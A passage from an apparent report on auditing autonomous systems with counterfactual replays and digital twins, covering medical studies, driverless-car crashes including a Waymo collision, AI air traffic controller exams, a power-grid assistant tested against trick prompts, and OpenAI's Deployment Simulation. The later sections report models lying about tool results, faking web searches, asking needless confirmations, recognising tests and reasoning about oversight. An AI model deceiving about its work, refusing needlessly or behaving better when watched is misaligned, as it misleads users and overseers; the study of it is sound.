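An auditor who accepts the two assumptions can say that B had at most an even chance of preventing this delay. Yet B was clearly the better choice beforehand, with a 50% chance of delivering on time compared with A's 20%. The agent may have chosen badly even though nobody can show that its choice caused the delay. An audit should report separately on whether the agent chose badly and whether its choice caused the delay.

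Lally and colleagues also looked for actions that would have done best in the worst case across all the models. They compared these with actions chosen using the Gumbel-max model, on 100 recorded episodes in each of five simulated settings. Their method's choices had a better average worst case in all five. In the more unpredictable settings, it often chose the recorded actions because no change was sure to help. For a simulated sepsis patient whose recorded outcome was very bad, neither method could reliably improve the result. An auditor may therefore find that no alternative would reliably have been better, and a method that always names a single best action can hide this.

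All these calculations start from a model of how the system usually behaves, which may be wrong. Oberst and Sontag tested this by simulating 1,000 sepsis patients and hiding two variables, blood glucose and whether the patient had diabetes. They trained a new treatment policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the original treatment under standard methods, although it was much worse. The average of the single-patient calculations was also too optimistic.

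The individual cases were more useful. About 10% of all the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data and predicted a quick discharge. An auditor who relied on that prediction alone would have blamed the doctors for a death that their treatment didn't cause. Oberst and Sontag propose using the method to choose cases for experts to review against the full medical record.

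### Searching for a small number of changes

With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. Most differ so much from what happened that they explain little. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best average result with at most k changes to the recorded actions. Their method works backwards from the end. At each step, it compares two options:

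- keep the recorded action, and continue with the same number of changes left;
- take the best different action, and continue with one change fewer.

The algorithm stores the best result for each combination of state, time and number of changes left, so it doesn't have to list every action sequence. With 20 states, ten actions and 20 steps, this takes roughly 80,000 small calculations for each change allowed. If a rule depends on earlier events, such as whether someone has approved the order, an auditor could track them in the same way as the number of changes left.

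The researchers applied this to 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The records gave the theme of each weekly session, from a list of 11, and the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale. Changing up to three themes would have made little difference for most patients, and the predicted improvement was above 3% for only a fifth of patients.

For one patient, the search improved the predicted result by 9.5%. It replaced some sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the symptoms had begun to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because people with severe symptoms find sessions on changing patterns of thought very hard. Her opinion supports the suggestion as a general approach, but it can't confirm what would have happened to this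 patient.

This search uses some hindsight because, before choosing the changes, it updates the odds at every step based on what happened next. If a session went badly, the search can avoid a theme that was about to fail, even though the therapist couldn't have known it would. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even the best possible policy can produce decisions that look poor in retrospect, and that their results don't suggest malpractice.

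An auditor can remove most of the hindsight by basing the alternative policy on the ordinary odds and the information available at each step, and using the updated odds only to estimate how that policy would have turned out.

The number of changes needed also depends on how precisely the data determine the probability of each outcome. Changing one dose might save a simulated patient under the best estimate, but not under another estimate that the data support almost as well. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) search for the smallest set of changes that achieves the desired average result under every such estimate and every causal model that fits the data. This makes it harder to blame a single decision when the evidence is weak.

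### How far back to start

Starting the search at an earlier point in the replay can only add alternatives. Nearly all crashes are avoidable if the search starts before the car leaves the depot, but very few are if it starts a tenth of a second before impact.

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a simple planner at a simulated junction with two other cars. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, an interval based on research into human reaction times, and tried to prevent the crash. They first tried adjusting three of the planner's settings, up to 100 times. If that didn't work, they let a cautious driving policy control the car. At each step, this policy compared 30 random actions and took the one that seemed least likely to end in a crash. The other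 cars' policies also ran again, so those cars could react.

They ran 15,000 tests for each type of traffic, using other cars that drove either in similar ways or in varied ones:

| Scene and other cars | Collisions | Avoided by new settings | Avoided only by the cautious policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns, similar driving | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns, varied driving | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
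| Crossing traffic, similar driving | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing traffic, varied driving | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

In one avoidable collision, the car ahead stopped suddenly in a bend. The planner was monitoring too narrow an area in front, so it braked but then sped up again and hit the car. A wider setting would have prevented this crash, although it might have caused trouble elsewhere. Knowing this is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that the planner could have chosen the wider setting at the time, because finding that setting meant trying many on a crash that had already happened.

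The label "unavoidable" means only that two particular searches failed, and a better driver might have succeeded. Nishiyama and colleagues also tested no other restart point, though with their settings the restart point can determine whether a crash is avoidable. The planner's car had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needed 2 metres to stop from that speed. Suppose it drove into a stationary car at top speed without braking. Two seconds before the crash, it was 4 metres away and could have stopped easily. Half a second before, it was 1 metre away, and full braking would only have cut the impact speed to 1.4 metres per second.

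The new driver in these tests also acts the moment the simulation restarts. A real system first has to notice the problem and choose a response, and US accident investigators have dealt with this delay in human pilots. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

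The NTSB's 2010 accident report describes trials in an Airbus simulator, with pilots who knew in advance what would happen. In 15 usable runs, they turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight ended in a successful landing. Five of the seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded. A later attempt at the same runway failed when the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, a delay the investigators added to allow for the time a crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do.

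One delayed run is little evidence, though a gliding aircraft does keep losing height while its crew decides what to do. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. The trials without a delay might suggest that the captain gave up a slightly better than even chance of reaching a runway, but the eight successes depended on knowing immediately that the engines wouldn't recover, and a failed attempt could have ended in a crowded city.

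A single restart point is a poor basis for a verdict. An auditor can try several, add a realistic delay to each, and report the latest one from which a compliant alternative still worked. The auditor can then check whether the system had any reason to act by that time.

### The Santa Monica collision

This question is central to a collision in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to the front of it and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet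 Suburban ahead. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* presents the collision as evidence for its software. It says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo built NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, to make this kind of comparison.

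Critics objected to where the comparison starts. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said a careful driver would have avoided a panic stop by slowing down during the school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted Waymo to release the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she appeared. The Robot Report said the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify without the video.

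In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco criticised Waymo's recent record on openness. But he said that its cars, unlike many human drivers, keep to the speed limit near schools, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was going 17 mph when it hit the girl, which was within the limit there. But Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, published on a local news site, that the car was probably going over 15 mph moments earlier, while still in the slower zone.

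That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. The car had recently turned from a stop sign, so it may still have been accelerating. If it left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within the next 5 metres, its acceleration was about 1.3 metres per second squared, which is ordinary for a car. The car's speed log would settle this. Newton's article also reports that the NTSB found no reckless behaviour and no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's own account contains neither finding.

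The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, opened its investigation on 28 January. According to the opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The notice contains no conclusions, and the NTSB was still working on the probable cause in September 2026.

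The two agencies also describe the street differently. In its notice, NHTSA mentions a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles, and says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. A replay has to reproduce the street accurately, because what was there determines when the girl came into view and what warning the car had before that.

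### What a slower approach would have changed

An illustrative calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a child comes into view 7.4 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The distance isn't from any investigation. It is chosen, along with the response times, so that the results at 17 mph match Waymo's two figures. At that speed the car covers 7.6 metres per second, so a response time of 0.5 seconds uses up 3.8 metres and leaves 3.6 for braking:

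impact speed = √(7.6² − 2 × 7 × 3.6) ≈ 2.7 metres per second, or about 6 mph

The same calculation for other speeds and response times gives:

| Approach speed | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | Hits the child at about 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.8 s | Hits the child at about 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.5 s | Stops after 6.6 metres |
| 15 mph | 0.8 s | Hits the child at about 9 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.8 s | Stops after 5 metres |

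At 17 mph, the quicker response makes a large difference, as Waymo says. But a driver with the slower response who approaches at 10 mph avoids the child with more than 2 metres to spare. Waymo's comparison can't show this if it used NIEON as published, because NIEON would also have started at 17 mph.

The table keeps the girl 7.4 metres away at every speed, much as the Chandler study adjusted its timing to preserve the conflict. But that morning, a slower car would have been further back when she stepped out. She crossed from the car's left and was almost past it when it hit her, so even a short delay might have let her get across.

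A 10 mph approach was physically possible and presumably allowed, since a speed limit is a maximum. Whether the software could have chosen it depends on what it had registered before the girl appeared, such as the school, the queue and any children on the pavement. The record of those detections would also show how early it had reason to slow down.

The slower approach must also make sense as a policy for every similar school street, including on mornings when nobody runs out. Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about nine seconds to a trip. That is a small burden each time, unlike refusing every purchase that looked like PR-2048.

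## Do tests in a twin predict behaviour after deployment?

Suppose Waymo changed its software so that its cars passed school queues at 10 mph. Engineers could run the new version on thousands of simulated streets, but the results would be useful only if they predicted how the cars behaved on real ones. To check, the engineers would have to record a forecast, release the software and compare the forecast with what the cars did. CausalSim's trial on live video viewers made this kind of comparison for one algorithm. Such checks are rare, partly because many systems tested in twins aren't in service yet.

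### AI air traffic controllers take a trainee exam

The AI controllers in Project Bluebird's twin don't yet direct real aircraft. The twin covers UK *en route* airspace, where aircraft fly between airports. Controllers divide this airspace into sectors. Pepper, Keane and colleagues explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) that a user can hand one or more sectors to an AI controller while the twin replays traffic elsewhere from recorded or live data. When an aircraft enters one of the AI's sectors, the twin stops replaying it and simulates it until it leaves the airspace. If the AI sends it on earlier or lower than the human controller did, it may meet replayed aircraft that can't respond.

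To simulate a flight, the twin starts from the industry's standard performance model, which predicts a single climb or descent for each type of aircraft. It replaces the model's fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with random values based on patterns in past flights, but keeps the energy equations that rule out impossible manoeuvres. Two runs of the same descent therefore give different but plausible paths.

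The twin can also produce just the most likely path. For Boeing 737-800s descending during the week starting 1 July 2019, that path's rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. The twin's training data came from a period that includes that week, so the comparison may overstate the twin's accuracy.

The AI controller picks from a list of common instructions, such as to fly a heading, climb to a level or contact the next sector. A simple pilot program carries out each instruction after a realistic delay, and users can make it simulate a misunderstood instruction. The AI controller has access only to the forecast wind, not to the "true" wind in which the aircraft fly.

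Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, used the twin to give AI controllers the exam that human trainees take at NATS' college. The five-month course is based on requirements set by the UK regulator. Developers can practise on about 30 exercises in an invented sector called Medway. The exam uses three other 30-minute exercises that the developers don't see beforehand. Instructors watch and grade each run, and a separate assessor then decides whether the AI is satisfactory in each area. It has to be satisfactory in all of them to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and "human factors", such as resilience after a mistake.

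They tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its constraints. After the January exam, the developers revised Hawk and entered it again in August:

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
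| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed, although the assessors noted for both that no aircraft came too close together. A program that only counted losses of separation would therefore have found nothing wrong. The college expects a controller's instructions to keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks again. For example, a controller might let one aircraft climb towards another's level, planning to turn it away in two minutes. If the radio fails before then, nothing prevents a conflict. A safe instruction would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed. Assessors found six cases in which Hawk hadn't ensured separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

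This is a good reason to have experts judge the runs, though experts also disagree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs by trainees and agents, and the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their scores were about as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

Hawk did improve on the exam, but both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises. The developers had read the assessors' comments on the January runs, so Hawk might have improved less on exercises they knew nothing about.

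The exam also differs from real airspace. To check their copy of the exam, Carvell and colleagues ran it with the instructions that trainees had given in the college's simulator. On average, the aircraft ended up within about a quarter of a nautical mile of their positions in that simulator. But this check only compares one simulator with another. The exam exercises also use the college simulator's aircraft dynamics instead of the randomly varying ones, so the grades don't measure how the agents would cope with the uncertainty that the twin was built to represent.

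Neither team reports a comparison with live operation, and Pepper and colleagues place live deployment outside the scope of their work. Aerospace America describes a planned 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time traffic data, act only inside the twin, and have its performance compared with that of human controllers. This would test whether the agent can handle current traffic at real speed. Speed matters because one agent's main problem in the first trials was a lack of processing power, according to the project's account published by the air traffic industry body CANSO. But the real aircraft would still follow the human controller's instructions, so the effects of any different instruction from the agent would only be simulated.

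### Enforced rules in a power-grid control room

Some results should carry over from a twin more reliably than others. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for control-room staff on a twin of the Greek transmission network. A language model chooses which analysis to run, and a separate layer of software checks each choice against four rules:

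- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- No request may use more than a set number of steps.
- No action with outside effects may go ahead without the operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from the grid software and not from the language model.

The researchers ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. No run broke the rules, even when the tasks contained attempts to trick the model. The assistant completed 90% to 94% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers removed the checking layer from one model, it acted without approval in all 45 runs that required approval.

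The rules should also hold in a real control room, as long as the software is sound, because ordinary program code enforces them whatever the model proposes. The success rate is less likely to hold, since it depends on how closely the 118 tasks resemble what operators ask. The runs also didn't test whether human approval works as a safeguard, because a script approved the proposals in place of an operator. A tired person might approve a bad one. Mylonas and colleagues call the study prototype-scale and say their statistical bounds apply to the benchmark, not to live operation. They plan a study with human operators.

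### Replaying ChatGPT conversations with the next model

OpenAI has published forecasts for a product in use and compared them with what happened. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method, Deployment Simulation, in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It works as follows:

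1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade every reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

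To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, for example, the researchers had it continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

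For ordinary chat, this method is more a replay than a twin. It uses recordings of users rather than a model of them, and it stops after one reply, before a user could react. Like a twin, it represents one particular service, uses recent data from that service, and predicts how the service will behave after a change. In the terms used for purchasing agents, it is a policy test.

Stopping after one reply avoids two of the difficulties with simulated alternatives. Everything before the cut has already happened, so the new reply can't have changed it. Researchers can also run the new model to get its reply instead of inferring it from old records. This removes the main obstacle Cornish and colleagues identified, at least for the reply itself. The method can't show what the reply would lead to, such as whether a user would act on bad advice.

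Replaying conversations can also miss behaviour that develops over several exchanges, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model. In preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this test set in launch decisions, and it covers nine of the harmful-content categories.

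In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The changes come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect. Only four of the changes concern GPT-5.4. Deployment Simulation predicted all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two.

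Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the tests predicted no change, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Once models stop failing tests built from old failures, those tests can't detect a change in behaviour elsewhere.

The advantage disappears for smaller changes. A count from the appendix of Williams and colleagues gives 14 of these in the same nine categories, of which Deployment Simulation got eight right and Challenging Prompts got nine. The lack of an advantage here matters less for release decisions, because small changes are less likely to affect them.

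### Did the forecasts get the rates right?

OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so repeating last month's rates could also give a high correlation.

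The more demanding comparison is with a forecast that nothing will change. Deployment Simulation came closer than this for 11 of the 20 categories of GPT-5.4's behaviour, but its average score was no better. The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies, and K is the number of those replies that show the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. The same relative error raises the score more for a common behaviour than for a rare one, so a few common categories largely determine the average.

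The individual forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong. All the rates in this table are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
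| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success. The rate tripled, and a developer who had assumed no change would have missed the increase. The forecast for made-up facts was a failure of about the same size, since it predicted that the rate would halve and the rate rose.

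The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Without this category, the two methods would have had almost the same average score.

Williams and colleagues point out that Deployment Simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it also matters how often a forecast of a large change is right. In the published rates, eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of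 those cases.

The method predicts direction better than exact rates partly because it compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 and the real rate from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the predicted direction was correct. Developers who use the method should therefore run the old model through the same replay instead of comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate.

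### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

A forecast is most convincing if nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but they hadn't looked at the data for checking the forecasts. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had made Deployment Simulation look better by comparison.

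On the average score for GPT-5.4's rates, the original forecasts did better than Challenging Prompts, but by a margin that could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did clearly better (p = 0.006), and after the corrections the advantage was borderline (p = 0.047). The researchers caution against treating the last figure as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. No version did significantly better than assuming that the rates would stay the same.

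This record is unusually open, and it shows that the best-known GPT-5.4 figures don't come from forecasts completed before release. It is still much stronger evidence than a benchmark score that nobody compares with later behaviour. Waymo's release tests, for instance, compare its software with a modelled driver instead of forecasting a crash rate.

The check cannot detect a kind of misbehaviour that the graders overlook. The same graders produced both the forecast and the "real" rate, so that misbehaviour would be missing from both, and the forecast would appear accurate. To detect dishonesty, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, which may contradict its claims. If future models' reasoning contains less of this evidence, the graders will miss more dishonesty.

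### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own users' conversations. This gives three rates to compare:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2 conversations ÷ replay of GPT-5.4 conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4 conversations ÷ real rate)

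In the first bracket, the model and the replay software are the same, so any difference comes from the conversations. In the second, the conversations come from the same service in the same period, so any systematic difference comes from the replay environment. The two errors can offset each other. If the old conversations doubled the forecast and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

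The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect the main reason is that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search today returns different results from the same search last month. It makes sense that the worst error concerned browser misuse, which depends on which tools the model has and how they respond.

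The conversations mattered less, probably because people used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within a single model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think using only the latest ones might have worked better.

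This is encouraging because a company can repair its own replay software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But Williams and colleagues don't report checking a forecast from the repaired software against a release.

The replay can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found it by running their automated search on a simulated release of that model, so they would have known about it before any user encountered it. They treat this as limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common behaviour. They also later underestimated its rate more than that of any other behaviour, so a replay that can reveal a problem may still give a poor estimate of how common it is.

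### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's reply often depends only on the conversation, but a coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and each result affects what it does next. The researchers couldn't let an unreleased agent use the real tools, because it might leak data or damage a live system, the kind of harm the test is meant to predict. They had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This makes the method a twin in the fuller sense, because it also models surroundings that respond to the agent.

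They tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent, Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded response when the agent made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and responses from other sessions;
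- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

The result shows that the simulation looked real to this judge, not that it was correct. A list of files can look plausible and still omit a file that would have changed the agent's behaviour. The tools' responses also came from GPT-5.4, so the judge may have shared the simulator's blind spots. The sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, which an auditor often won't have.

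Comparing rates of misbehaviour in simulation and in real use is a better test. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, the rates were close to the real ones, "just about" within the margin of error according to OpenAI. But this is the easiest case, because a model replaying its own sessions will often make the same calls, and the simulator can copy the recorded answers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when a new model takes a different path. They also used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report whether the forecast was right.

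### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A test also fails to predict behaviour after deployment if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. To see how often this might happen with GPT-5.2, the researchers asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how others oversee or judge it.

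| Type of conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming how it is scored) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of coding and question-answering ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

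The replayed conversations looked like tests only slightly more often than real ones did, which isn't surprising, since real people wrote the prompts. The ordinary tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

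Recognising a test does not always affect the result, since a model that knows it is taking a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. But an automated monitor judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions far more in the tests for scheming and reward hacking than in the replays. A good result on such a test may therefore overstate how well the model will behave after deployment.

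In the comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might detect the change in style. The comparison also tested only one model, and a more capable one might detect cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI's conversations are private, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older models. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of them.

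Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help spot large differences between models, but not to settle a close comparison.

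Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty and related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could have been due to chance. Williams and colleagues also note that WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, so it may work less well for other companies' models. Because WildChat contains ordinary chat, they say that forecasting agents' behaviour would require validating a different public source.

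### Rare harms and new uses

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing an example, while a service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. The researchers suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for this, but that helps only if someone can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

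The sample also leaves out much of what people do with the models. It excludes business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A low rate in the sample is weak evidence about any of these.

New uses are an even harder problem, because no amount of old data covers them. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool for sending money, earlier conversations would contain no payments to replay. The GPT-5 releases were similar enough for old conversations to remain a fair guide, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

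Developers therefore still need tests written specifically for rare harms and new abilities, but these are the tests a model can most easily recognise. Developers can make them harder to recognise by building them from real conversations or a realistic simulation of the tools. They can also check whether the model still classifies them as tests before relying on the result.

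## Can an outside auditor rely on a twin run by the operator?

The operator of an autonomous system usually holds the logs, builds the twin, chooses the scenarios and sets the benchmark. For example, Waymo used its own sensor data, driver model and simulation to compare its car in the Santa Monica collision with an attentive human driver. The comparison may be right, but an outsider has to ask Waymo for almost everything needed to check it.

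### The operator's case and the auditor's

An operator has good reasons to keep control of its twin. The engineers who built a simulator know best where it goes wrong, and an outsider who misuses it may find faults that aren't there. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, partly reflects this reasoning. Officials examine a manufacturer's simulations, but they are not allowed to substitute their own judgement of the simulation team's competence for the manufacturer's.

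Logs also contain other people's data. A robotaxi's logs include passengers' home addresses and video of pedestrians, and a purchasing agent's log may include suppliers' confidential prices. The software inside the twin may also be the company's most valuable trade secret.

The auditor's objection holds even if everyone is honest, because an operator could get a favourable result without falsifying anything. A replay involves dozens of choices, such as how fast a modelled driver responds and where the episode starts, and more than one option may be reasonable. The operator makes these choices knowing which result it would prefer. In the tests of driving planners, changing the traffic model was enough to reverse the ranking of two of them.

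Operators can let outsiders make some of these choices, as Waymo did when an outside firm reconstructed the Chandler crashes without knowing who its client was. But Waymo still supplied the simulator and decided how the other drivers would behave.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because an auditor can make many useful checks without seeing the source code.

### What an auditor can check without rebuilding the twin

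A *sealed log* protects the record from later changes. As the system writes each record, software computes a short code from it, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Each code also depends on the one before it:

codeₙ = H(recordₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function. Changing an old record would change its code and every later code. The operator sends the latest code to an outside party every few minutes, and the code reveals almost nothing about the records.

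Suppose the alert about supplier S-17 had reached the purchasing agent at 10:00, an hour before the agent recommended approving PR-2048, and the operator later changed the time of receipt to 14:00 to excuse the agent. The codes would no longer match those that the outside party received that morning. But sealing can't show that a record was true or complete when it was sealed. If the software never logged the alert, or its clock was wrong, the codes would still match. To find missing records, the auditor needs a second source, such as the alert service's list of the alerts it sent.

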